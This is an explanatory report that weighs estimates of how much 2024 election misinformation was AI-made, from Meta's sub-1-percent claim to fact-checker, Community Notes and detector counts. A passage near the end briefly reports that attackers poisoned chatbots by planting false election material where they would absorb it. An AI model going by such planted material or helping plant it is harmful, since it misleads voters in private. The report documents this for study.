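# How much 2024 election misinformation was made with AI

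## What is being counted, and Meta's figure of less than 1 percent

As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024, in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the European Union and elsewhere. Generative AI, software that makes text, images, audio or video on request, was cheap and easy to use, and many people expected it to produce a large number of fakes during the campaigns. Several organisations tried to count them. In every count, AI accounted for a minority of the misinformation, usually a small one, with figures from under 1 percent to about 7 percent. But the organisations counted different things. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, divided its count by everything its fact-checkers had found false, on any subject. Others divided by election falsehoods alone, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, listed individual viral fakes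 without calculating a share.

### What people feared

The worry was mainstream. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that industry and governments needed to work together "right now" on generative AI's role in the next year's elections (The New Daily, 2023). Two months later, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

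*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) analyses the best-documented measure of public feeling, a survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2023. Asked how concerned they were that AI "could be used" to spread misinformation during the presidential election, 38.8 percent said somewhat and 44.6 percent said very, so about four in five were concerned. Only 9.5 percent had no concern, and the rest did not know. The polling firm filled demographic quotas instead of drawing a random sample, so the decimals mean little. People who followed AI news more often, and those who got it from television, were more likely to be worried. Having used a tool such as ChatGPT made no clear difference. Because the question asked only what AI could be used for, a "very concerned" respondent would not be proved wrong if AI turned up in only one false post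 out of a hundred.

### What goes into a share

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. AI-generated content is anything made wholly or partly with generative AI. It need not be false. In India, for example, candidates used AI to translate their campaign material into local languages. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of a person or event. A cheap fake misleads without AI, for instance by slowing down real footage, cutting it, or giving it the wrong caption. Cheap fakes are older and more common than deepfakes. According to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, most of the falsehoods that went viral in 2024 relied on manipulated context, such as a photograph labeled with the wrong location, rather than doctored media.

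The AI share is then a simple fraction:

AI share = number of AI-generated items ÷ total number of items counted

The main difficulty with these percentages is the denominator, and a percentage given without one means very little. The same hundred deepfakes would make up a large share of all viral election videos, a small share of all election falsehoods and a tiny share of everything posted in a year.

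The counts also depend on which items fact-checkers choose. They look for claims that are spreading, that matter and that they can check, so the selection isn't random. They may pick a striking deepfake of a candidate because it is a deepfake, which would raise the AI share. But they can also miss AI use, which lowers the share. A fact-checker can establish that a post is false without learning how it was made, and a false paragraph written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person. Such a post is included in the total but not counted as AI-made. Nearly all of these counts also ignore reach, the number of times people saw an item, so a fake that forty people saw counts as much as one that ten million saw.

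### Meta's statement of December 2024

Clegg (2024) published Meta's account of the year, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, on 3 December 2024, four weeks after the US presidential election. He wrote that Meta had run operations centres for major elections in the United States, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, and for the European Parliament elections. He also wrote that the feared wave of deepfakes and AI-run disinformation campaigns had not materialised "in a significant way", and that any effect was "modest and limited in scope".

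Clegg supported this with three pieces of evidence, only one of which is a percentage. The first was that Meta's image generator, Imagine, had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in the month before election day. This count of attempts at one tool shows that many people wanted such pictures, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many were joking, repeated the same request, or got the picture from another company's generator. The second concerned organised disinformation. Meta had taken down around 20 new covert influence operations during the year, and found that the covert networks it watched had made "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" from generative AI. Meta looks for such networks by their behaviour, such as fake accounts acting together, so more convincing fakes would not have done much to help them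 avoid detection. Some of their work also appeared on other platforms. Clegg mentioned fake videos about the US election, linked to Russia by American intelligence agencies, that were posted on X and Telegram and reached Meta's apps only in a few reposts.

The third piece is Clegg's well-known statement that, during the election period in the eleven contests, "ratings on AI content related to elections, politics and social topics" together made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation".

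At a briefing for reporters, he called the gap between what people had expected and what had appeared "quite significant", but Dawn reported that Meta intended to stay vigilant because the tools would probably become more sophisticated and widespread. That has since happened, at least in political advertising. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks campaign advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in that year's midterm campaigns, against $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Many of these ads may mislead nobody, so the increase cannot be compared with Meta's figure of less than 1 percent, but it suggests that 2024 was an early stage in the use of AI in campaigns.

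### Less than 1 percent of what?

News coverage changed the figure's meaning within days. Typical headlines were PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) and Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. Government Technology's *How much election-related misinformation on Meta's apps was made by AI?* answers "Less than 1 percent." The Washington Times (2024) reported much the same. The last three articles also quote Clegg's actual wording a few lines further down.

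That wording does not support the headlines. The numerator of Clegg's fraction is limited to elections, politics and social topics. The denominator is "all fact-checked misinformation", which, as worded, includes false health cures, doctored weather pictures, celebrity hoaxes and anything else the fact-checkers reviewed in those months.

Suppose, for illustration, that fact-checkers rated 1,000 items as misinformation, that 200 of them were about politics, and that 8 of those 200 were made with AI. Dividing as Clegg did gives 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8 percent, so "less than 1 percent" is true. But the AI share of political misinformation is 8 out of 200, or 4 percent, which is five times as much. Clegg's fraction also leaves out AI fakes that aren't about politics. If 30 of the 800 non-political items were AI fakes (miracle cures promoted with a film star's cloned voice, say), the AI share of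 all misinformation would be 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8 percent, while Clegg's figure would still be 0.8 percent.

The AI share of political misinformation must have been below 1 percent divided by *p*, where *p* is the proportion of all fact-checked misinformation that was political in Clegg's broad sense. Meta did not publish *p*. If it was half, the AI share was under 2 percent; if a fifth, under 5 percent; if a tenth, under 10 percent. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found an AI share of 6 percent in its own collection of election falsehoods. Meta's figure is compatible with a share that high only if *p* was less than about one sixth, which seems low for months of heavy campaigning, especially as "social topics" could cover a good deal. AI was probably rarer in what Meta's partners checked than in some other collections, but the statement alone is not enough to establish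 that.

"Ratings" are verdicts by fact-checkers, but Clegg did not say whether the total also counts verdicts or counts posts instead. He gave no dates for "the election period". The total presumably covers the same countries and weeks as the AI content, but he did not say so.

### What outsiders could not check

Clegg's post gives only an upper limit. It doesn't give the number of AI items or the total, explain how anyone decided that an item was AI-made, or break the figure down by country. An average over eleven elections could hide a deepfake problem confined to Pakistan or Indonesia. The post also gives no figures for views, so readers can't tell whether almost nobody or half an electorate had seen the AI items that fact-checkers caught.

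The total also has gaps because of how the programme worked. According to PolitiFact, one of Meta's American partners, Meta collected content that might need checking, and the fact-checkers chose what to check using their own editorial standards. Meta had no general definition of misinformation to give them; its policy sets out only particular kinds, as Čejková points out in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. "Fact-checked misinformation" was therefore whatever the partners had the time and reason to rate. PolitiFact also reports that the programme was small for the size of the platforms, that a verdict could take several days, and that Meta exempted politicians. The exemption matters because some of the best-known AI fakes of 2024 came from a politician's own account. Trump shared AI-generated images that falsely showed Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him. If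 a candidate had posted those images on Facebook, fact-checkers could not have rated the post, and it would have been in neither the numerator nor the denominator of Clegg's fraction.

*When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how a team at New York University tried to produce a rival count by building an archive of AI use in American political communication. Platforms had by then cut off most of the large-scale data that academics once relied on, so the team turned to Meta's and Google's public libraries of political ads. Both companies label some ads as digitally created, but the downloadable data omits the label, so research assistants had to open the ads and look for a small grey line of text. They ended up with 71 examples, and three other tracking projects had fewer than 100 each. Brennen and his co-authors reasonably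 conclude that such small archives show how hard AI content was to find, but provide little evidence of how much there was. They are equally critical of those who declared 2024 "the AI election that wasn't" and those who had predicted disaster.

In Meta's favour, nobody else was in a position to produce the number. Clegg (2024), in *Testimony of Nick Clegg*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that September that more than three billion people used Meta's apps every day. Meta had nearly 100 fact-checking partners around the world, and the verdicts came from them, not from Meta's own staff. The outside counts mostly cover one country, one platform or one organisation's files, while Meta could look across eleven elections on five continents with roughly the same procedure in each. The company had an obvious interest in a low figure, having spent the year promising to keep deceptive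 AI content under control. That is a reason to want the data, but it is not evidence that the figure is wrong. The figure is probably sound as a statement that AI fakes about politics were a very small part of what fact-checkers on Meta's apps dealt with.

### The end of the American programme

On 7 January 2025, five weeks after Clegg's post, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. The programme ended there on 7 April, and from that day no new fact-check labels appeared on American content, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). Its replacement copies X's Community Notes system, in which users write notes that correct posts or add context, and rate each other's notes. A note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

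Meta therefore cannot repeat its 2024 calculation for the United States. The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections there since the fact-checking programme began in 2016 for which it had no fact-checkers' ratings to use. It can still repeat the calculation elsewhere for now. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites press reports that Meta renewed the contracts of fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026 with less money. Less money presumably means fewer checks, which would change the total even if the method stayed the same. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, which was on Clegg's list. The company's guide to the system, *Community Notes*, confirms that Meta intends to move away from fact-checking in these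 countries once it is confident that notes work, though Meta has set no date. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the board asked Meta not to treat notes as a substitute, partly because their writers often rely on fact-checkers' work.

An AI share calculated from Community Notes would measure something different from Meta's earlier share, which was based on fact-checks. By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million American contributors, who had produced over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, finds it hard to read these figures as success. Meta responds that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did, but they appear mostly on different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than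 fact-checking*, looked at the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on just 3 percent of them. A change in the AI share between 2024 and 2026 might therefore reflect only the change in who was choosing the posts.

Notes could provide a better count for two reasons. Politicians' posts are eligible for them, though advertisements are not. Meta also told the Oversight Board that it plans to release the full text of notes, with their ratings, as downloadable data, which anyone could use to calculate an AI share. It had not done so when the board wrote its opinion.

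## The AI share of falsehoods caught by fact-checkers and Community Notes

Meta's figure compares political AI content with a total that covers every subject. Two outside counts cover the same subjects in both numbers, and both put the AI share at 6 or 7 percent, though only one of them is about an election. Both include only items that someone had already judged false or misleading, so the results depend a good deal on who was judging and what they noticed.

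### Falsehoods about the American election

The News Literacy Project catalogued viral falsehoods about the candidates and the voting process from the summer of 2024 until the presidential race was over. Partway through, 45 of its 672 examples (6.7 percent) involved AI, according to its *Track the trends*. Most of the AI items were invented pictures of Trump, Biden or Harris. Some were flattering, like one of Trump praying in a church, and others were hostile, like those of Harris in communist dress. In the final count, 6 percent of 941 examples involved AI, according to the group's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*.

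The two figures give a rough estimate of AI's share late in the campaign. Allowing for rounding, 6 percent of 941 is between 52 and 61 examples. Subtracting the AI examples in the partway count leaves 7 to 16 among the 269 examples the group added later, or 3 to 6 percent. If the group added examples roughly as they appeared, its collection contains no late surge of deepfakes.

The most common technique in the database, with 147 examples, was to state something false and offer no evidence for it, which the group calls "sheer assertion". These examples could reasonably be left out if the concern is fabricated evidence. That leaves 794 falsehoods that came with some kind of evidence and raises the AI share to about 7 percent (56 out of 794, taking the middle of the range).

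The group also found people dismissing real photographs as AI, including pictures of the crowds at Harris's rallies in August and a photograph of Tim Walz's second cousins supporting Trump. These falsehoods were about AI but didn't require AI to make, so they belong in the total but not among the AI items. They may be one reason why AI seemed more prominent in the campaign than the 6 percent suggests.

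A share also gives every falsehood the same weight, though some mattered far more than others. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reviewed the year for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two of the biggest false stories of the last weeks were the claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets and a set of claims about federal relief work after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI drove neither. Trump's claim that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote did not depend on AI either. He repeated it in speeches and interviews, and in October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Much of the misleading video that PolitiFact checked was cheap fakes. Even the Russian operations that American intelligence agencies exposed used actors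 more often than AI, as in a staged video of a woman who said that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

AI played a secondary part in the pet story. Trump and his running mate JD Vance made the claim, and AI pictures of the supposed cruelty then spread widely online. How much the story adds to the AI share depends on what is counted. A database of claims would list it once, as a falsehood that started without AI, while a database of posts might list hundreds of AI pictures illustrating it. PolitiFact's review gives no percentage, so it can't confirm the News Literacy Project's figure, but it suggests that weighting falsehoods by importance would have lowered the AI share.

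### Misleading posts on X

The largest count uses Community Notes to identify misleading posts on X. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected every note rated "helpful" between January 2023 and January 2025, a total of 94,343 notes on 82,076 misleading posts. They classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.33 percent, as AI-generated.

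They gave the text of each note to Gemma 3, a Google language model, and asked whether the note referred to AI-generated content, rather than trying to detect AI in the posts themselves. Note writers often mention when a picture is a deepfake, and they may have traced the original or spotted the creator's watermark. They counted a post as AI-generated if at least one helpful note on it referred to AI. This avoids the errors of software that tries to recognise AI images from their pixels, but it misses AI posts whose notes explained the falsehood without mentioning AI.

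To test the labels, three trained people looked at 100 pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair that seemed more likely to be AI-generated. They did the same for the study's other labels, such as topic and tone. Their average agreement with the model ranged from 83 to 99 percent, depending on the label. This is good agreement, but choosing between two posts is easier than judging one alone, and the test doesn't measure how often the model wrongly marked an ordinary post as AI. Ordinary posts outnumbered AI posts by more than twelve to one, so if the model had wrongly marked 1 in 100 of them, over 750 of the 6,024 posts it labeled as AI would be mistakes. But the model rated nearly all its answers as high-confidence, and dropping the rest lowers the AI share only to 6.9 percent.

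The data cover two full years, more than 50 languages and every subject from health to football, not just the 2024 elections, and only half of the posts are in English. But the paper breaks down AI and non-AI posts separately by medium and topic, so the AI share can be calculated for narrower groups of posts. An image, video or GIF was attached to 87.37 percent of the 6,024 AI posts, or about 5,263, and to 69.84 percent of the 76,052 other posts, or about 53,115. The AI share among posts with media is therefore 5,263 out of 58,378, or 9 percent. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

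| Misleading posts counted (X, January 2023 to January 2025) | AI share |
|---|---|
| All posts with a helpful note | 7.3% |
| Posts with attached media | 9.0% |
| Posts without attached media | 3.2% |
| Posts about politics | 6.1% |
| Posts about entertainment | 13.0% |
| Posts about health | 2.6% |
| Posts that note writers marked as containing manipulated media | 34.5% |

The political share, 6.1 percent, is the one to compare with the News Literacy Project's 6 percent. The match is partly luck, since the News Literacy Project counted American campaign rumours and the other total covers political posts from all over the world. Still, two groups using quite different methods found AI in about one political falsehood in sixteen. The share in the last row is much higher because it covers only pictures and videos that someone had already judged to be doctored, and most misleading posts contain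 none. Note writers attributed roughly a third of those pictures and videos to AI.

Drolsbach and her co-authors also had Gemma rate how believable and how harmful each post was. It gave the lowest grade for believability to 77 percent of the AI posts and 62 percent of the others, and it rated 38 percent of the AI posts and 28 percent of the others low in potential harm. These ratings are weak evidence about how many people the posts fooled, because they come from a model that was told users had flagged every post as misleading. They are consistent with the posts' subject matter, since AI posts were almost twice as likely as the others to be about entertainment.

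Yet the AI posts spread further, receiving on average 17 percent more reposts, 48 percent more likes and 40 percent more impressions (times X displayed them). Some of that gap came from what the posts contained and who posted them, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for topic, tone, media type, month, and account features such as follower count. The AI posts still had 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more impressions. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because the regression can't control for everything that makes a post entertaining. The AI share of impressions, however, depends on the uncorrected averages. If AI posts were 7.3 percent of the total and were displayed 40 percent more often on average, they accounted for about 10 percent of all impressions in the dataset, so counting posts alone somewhat understates how much AI misinformation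 people on X came across.

A note appears only after opposing sides agree on it, which may inflate the AI share. They presumably agree more readily that a picture is AI-generated than on a correction to a claim about immigration or taxes. If so, contested political falsehoods are under-represented in the total, and the true AI share of misleading posts on X was lower than 7 percent.

### What fact-checkers pick and what they miss

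Professional fact-checkers have biases of their own, and *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024), a study led by Google researchers, measures one of them. Its 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact-checks, the most recent from November 2023. About 80 percent of recent claims depended on an image, video or audio. When the raters sorted the images by how they misled, the most common method at every point with enough data was to put a false description on a picture, very often an unaltered one. Altered and fabricated images were the least common of the three main groups, behind images that mainly served to display a written claim.

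AI images were a tiny part of the fabricated group until early 2023. They then rose quickly, and by the end of the study they were nearly as common as conventionally edited photographs. The News Literacy Project began its count after that rise, so unfamiliarity with the tools can't explain its low figure.

Part of the rise came from a change in what fact-checkers noticed. The researchers calculated a "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks that each image received. For AI images it rose sharply in early 2023, around the time that a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral and one organisation after another debunked it. A tally of fact-checks, unlike a tally of distinct images, would have counted that picture many times. The index fell back within months to about the level for other altered images, so by 2024 repeated debunking of the same AI fakes was probably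 not inflating the AI share by much.

Fact-checkers prefer striking, checkable claims, which could inflate AI's share of the falsehoods they catch. They can usually determine whether a video is real, but often can't determine whether an insinuation about a candidate's motives is true.

Other errors lower the measured share. The AMMeBa raters followed the fact-checks rather than their own judgment, and in several cases they saw images with the hallmarks of AI that the fact-checker had not identified as AI-made. AI-written text is even harder to identify. In the X data, the AI share of posts without attached media was only 3 percent, and some of those posts linked to a fake picture or video elsewhere. The low share could mean that few people used chatbots to write false posts or that note writers could not tell when they had, and none of these counts can distinguish between the two explanations.

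Fact-checkers also see little of what people send each other in private messages, unless someone passes it on to them. This is a particular problem in countries like India, where fact-checkers have studied false images circulating on WhatsApp for years. Three Indian sites, BOOM, NewsMobile and Factly, supplied about 14,600 of the fact-checks in AMMeBa, or 11 percent. But its data cover only fact-checks in English and end several months before India voted in 2024.

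For pictures and video, the errors that raise the AI share and those that lower it may roughly cancel out, and a single-digit percentage looks right for 2024. For text, the counts give only a minimum.

### The share in 2025 and 2026

The News Literacy Project closed its database after the 2024 race, and nobody appears to have published a comparable AI share for the American midterms of November 2026. The best continuous series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network funded by the European Union. Every month it asks its fact-checkers how many articles they published and how many dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. The questionnaire goes to 55 organisations, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory body, and between 32 and 38 answered in the months given here. EDMO calls what it counts disinformation, whether or not anyone intended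 to deceive.

EDMO's chart of the AI share begins in March 2023. The share reached a record 12 percent (210 of 1,722 articles) in October 2025, so it was no higher in any month of 2024. EDMO (2026) linked the record to the release of several new generative AI programs in 2025. The 12 percent limit is consistent with the American and X figures, though it applies to falsehoods on all subjects.

The record did not last. In December 2025 the share was 16 percent (252 of 1,605 articles), according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). It reached 20 percent in January 2026 and again in March, when EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) recorded 338 AI cases in 1,690 articles. It fell to about 11 percent in May, then rose to 15 percent in June (210 of 1,361 articles in EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026)). In September it was 15 percent again (235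 of 1,525 in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026)).

ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 291 of 867 fact-checked claims from around the world in April 2026, or 34 percent. This is much higher than EDMO's figure, but EDMO's data are more reliable than a sample of this kind because they come directly from the organisations that did the checking. Both shares are well above the 6 or 7 percent from 2024.

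The 2024 share no longer holds for misinformation in general, at least in Europe. By 2026, fact-checkers there were finding AI in about one in six or seven cases in an ordinary month and one in five at the peaks. EDMO counts articles, so a fake that ten organisations debunk counts ten times, and fact-checkers may have become better at recognising AI. But either effect would have to be large to explain a rise from 12 to 20 percent in three months.

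It is harder to tell whether the share has risen as much for election falsehoods, because EDMO's figures rose mostly on other subjects. In March 2026, 39 percent of all the articles were about the war with Iran, which people illustrated with invented missile strikes and surrendering soldiers. In June, AI videos of women in the stands at the World Cup became a trend, many of them sexualised and some made for money. Fact-checkers also found deepfake videos of the Hungarian opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, before Hungary's election in April 2026. But EDMO did not publish an AI share for that campaign, and it can't be calculated from the monthly totals.

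## How many AI fakes circulated, and how many people saw them

Fact-checkers and note writers start with falsehoods and find out how many involved AI, but other researchers started by looking for AI content. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) found 27 viral AI fakes across the British, French and European Parliament elections. University teams in California and Canada ran detection software over huge collections of election posts, both true and false, and the Californian team flagged 12 percent of the election images it examined on X as AI-generated. The CETaS and Californian figures can both be right because most AI images never go viral and many mislead nobody.

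### Lists of viral fakes

In May 2024, CETaS published its first count, which found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to the technology news site TechInformed. That 17 percent is a share of elections rather than of misinformation, and an election with one known fake presumably counted the same as one with hundreds. In June and July the researchers followed three European campaigns. They confirmed 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In November they reported volumes in the United States that were "far higher" but "still relatively moderate". *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a detailed account of that report by the Australian law firm Gilbert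 + Tobin, gives no number of American cases.

CETaS found its cases for the British election by monitoring what other people had published about AI in the campaign, its lead researcher on elections told a parliamentary committee (Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). Many of his examples come from BBC, ABC and Channel 4 journalists. CETaS would probably have missed a fake that smeared a candidate no reporter was following.

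The number of cases found depends on the search. *France*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), identifies 14 AI cases in France alone, more than CETaS found in France and the whole EU. Its researchers reviewed 482 news articles from January to mid-July 2024 and included parody and voter profiling, while CETaS looked for viral disinformation and deepfakes from a period of about two months.

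The size of a "case" also varies. CETaS's American examples include both a single invented celebrity endorsement and networks of automated accounts with apparent links to Russia or China. In one campaign, the operators used AI software to create many fake X profiles, which then posted, and liked and commented on each other's posts. The number of cases therefore doesn't measure volume, though counting a network and a doctored picture as one case each is sensible for anyone looking for new threats.

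The longest list for the American election has the same limits. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2025) gathered 414 deepfakes from an incident database, fact-checking sites and news alerts for the word "deepfake". It kept 231 after removing those that had gone offline, fell outside May to December 2024 or came from unsuitable sites. Six days in mid-August account for 149 of the 231, and at least half of all days have no new deepfakes. The researchers connect the bursts to major campaign events, in this case the Democratic convention, but journalists and database editors may also have been looking harder that week.

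None of these lists comes with a total, so nobody can calculate an AI share from them.

### How three deepfakes spread

CETaS also commissioned tracking data on three of the best-known American deepfakes to find out who had spread them. One was a parody campaign video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls Biden senile and says she does not "know the first thing about running the country". Another showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump.

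People spread these fakes much more than bots did. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris video all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views who had shared misleading content before, and none showed the usual signs of automation. The video peaked after Elon Musk, who had already endorsed Trump, reposted it. Musk had 192 million followers, and his post gave no sign that the video was a parody except a laughing emoji, according to SpaceDaily. Despite its reach, the video counts as only one item in a list of cases.

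The Secret Service fake spread partly through people trying to debunk it. Three of its ten most influential amplifiers were American news providers and a fourth was a fact-checking organisation. All four made clear that it was fake, but Gilbert + Tobin report that deepfakes often peaked only after mainstream outlets had picked them up. This makes it harder to use views as a measure of deception, because someone who first sees a fake in an article debunking it adds to the attention it receives without being fooled.

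### Did the fakes change a result?

CETaS found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated misinformation meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell gives two reasons. There was little AI-generated misinformation compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. And people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes reinforced partisan divisions rather than swaying undecided voters.

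The first reason fits the News Literacy Project's 6 percent, although CETaS counted only AI cases and so could not make the comparison from its own lists. The second is plausible, but the tracking data show who shared the fakes, and other people saw them too. At least some of Musk's followers must have been undecided. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) fairly acknowledges the problem when it calls for platforms to give researchers more data. Without that data, outsiders can't find out which voters saw a fake, let alone what they did next.

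CETaS's May 2024 report also pointed out that election results had not clearly departed from the polls. This rules out only a large, late swing, because polls often miss by a few points and a fake that changed minds early in a campaign would have changed the polls too. Gilbert + Tobin, however, mention a survey in which 48 percent of Americans felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. That figure is hard to believe as a measure of changed votes, since people are poor judges of what persuaded them, and some may have been thinking of fakes that made them angrier at a candidate they already opposed.

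The harms that CETaS documented were mostly indirect, and they did not depend on AI changing an election result or producing a large share of the misinformation. Some voters could no longer tell whether genuine election material was real. Social media users claimed that Biden's televised address about leaving the race was a fake, citing the colour of his skin. In Britain, a rumour spread that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. People also made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom described feeling distressed or sick. Stockwell warns that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office.

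A year later, CETaS was more concerned about new kinds of misuse. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams that exploited elections, attempts to reduce turnout (not entirely new, given the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire), and more sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. Some political parties were making matters worse. Attackers were also poisoning chatbots' data by planting false material where chatbots would absorb it. A voter who then asks a chatbot about the election may get a false answer in private, which fact-checkers can't find and counts of posts wouldn't include. By February 2026, CETaS was also urging the British government to prepare for AI disinformation after terror attacks and other emergencies, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026).

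### Scanning every election image on X

A detector is a model that labels an image or text as AI-generated or not. Researchers who use one can include posts that no journalist noticed and calculate what share of the total was flagged. For *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a team at the University of Southern California collected posts from 1 July to 30 September 2024 that contained keywords about the presidential election. The dataset had 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images from 3.1 million users, and the team's detectors flagged 12.33 percent of the images and 1.37 percent of the texts. *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper that concentrates on images, also reports an image figure of about 12 percent.

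The 12 percent is a share of all images in the election posts the team could process, not of misinformation, and the team did not check whether any of the images were false. It therefore can't be compared with the 6 or 7 percent from fact-checkers and Community Notes.

The detectors flagged images at nine times the rate of texts, but X had far more texts, so the percentages work out to roughly 340,000 flagged texts and 275,000 flagged images.

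Chen and colleagues also found that about 10 percent of image sharers posted 80 percent of the AI images, and about 3 percent of text sharers posted 80 percent of the AI texts. These percentages must refer to everyone who posted any election image or text, not only those who shared AI images or texts. About 88,000 users shared at least one AI image. If a tenth of them had posted 80 percent of the 275,000 AI images, the other 79,000 would have shared 55,000 between them, which is less than one each. A tenth of all 379,000 people who posted images is about 38,000, or more than two fifths of those who shared any AI image, so the habit was fairly widespread. By comparison, Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found 0.1 percent of Twitter users shared almost 80 percent of the fake news about the 2016 election.

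Some accounts had much more influence than others. The researchers ranked users by how many AI posts they had made and how often others reposted them. The top 1 percent for images comprised 128 accounts, of which 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and the rest had no clear affiliation. Five in six paid for X Premium, which gives an account's replies priority. The top accounts also scored higher than other sharers on a test for automated behaviour, whereas CETaS found no obvious bots among the main sharers of the Harris video. Accounts rank highly if they repeatedly post AI images with some success, but one celebrity may be enough to make a single post spread widely.

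### Why false alarms matter

The team asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, whether each image was AI-generated, and got a usable answer for about 90 percent of them. They had tested it on 1,200 AI images (from DALL-E, Midjourney and a collection of fake Twitter profile faces) and 1,200 ordinary pictures from the web. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed AI images and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The text detector, which they trained on human tweets from the 2020 election and imitations by four AI models, also scored 0.96.

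But half of the test images were AI-generated. Most images in real posts are not, so even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the count, which could have happened in the Community Notes study. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and that a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It catches 19 of the 20 AI images but also flags 49 of the 980 ordinary ones. The apparent AI share is then 68 images, or 6.8 percent, more than three times the true 2 percent.

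Researchers can correct for this if they know two things about the detector: its sensitivity, the proportion of AI images it catches, and its specificity, the proportion of ordinary images it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share consists of the AI images it catches plus its false alarms, and solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

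Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, give both rates. They built their own detector and ran it on 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of Canada's election in April 2025. It flagged 5.9 percent of the images. The team also tested it on 1,220 images from the same social media data, after establishing by hand which were AI-generated. It was right about 99.2 percent of the real images and 77.9 percent of the fakes. The corrected share is:

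(0.059 + 0.992 − 1) ÷ (0.779 + 0.992 − 1) = 0.051 ÷ 0.771 ≈ 6.6 percent

The detector mistook more AI images for real ones than real images for AI, so the true share of AI images was a little higher than the raw figure. The test set included only 163 fakes, so the margin of error is roughly 5 to 8 percent.

Chen and colleagues report F1 without the two separate rates, and a score of 0.96 on their test is compatible with a wide range of combinations. Applying the same formula to their 12.33 percent gives very different answers:

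| False alarms among ordinary images | AI images caught | True AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 13.4% |
| 2% | 94% | 11.2% |
| 4% | 96% | 9.1% |
| 6% | 98% | 6.9% |
| 8.3% | 100% | 4.4% |

Even this range assumes that GPT-4o was as accurate on election posts as on the test images. Election posts are full of memes, posters and heavily edited graphics, which it may have misclassified as AI more often than ordinary web pictures. It may also have missed realistic images from newer generators. The Canadian detector flagged 7.9 percent of images on X, or about 9 percent after correction. That is close to the middle row, but it comes from a different election in a different year. The 12 percent figure could well be right, but it could also be too high by half or more.

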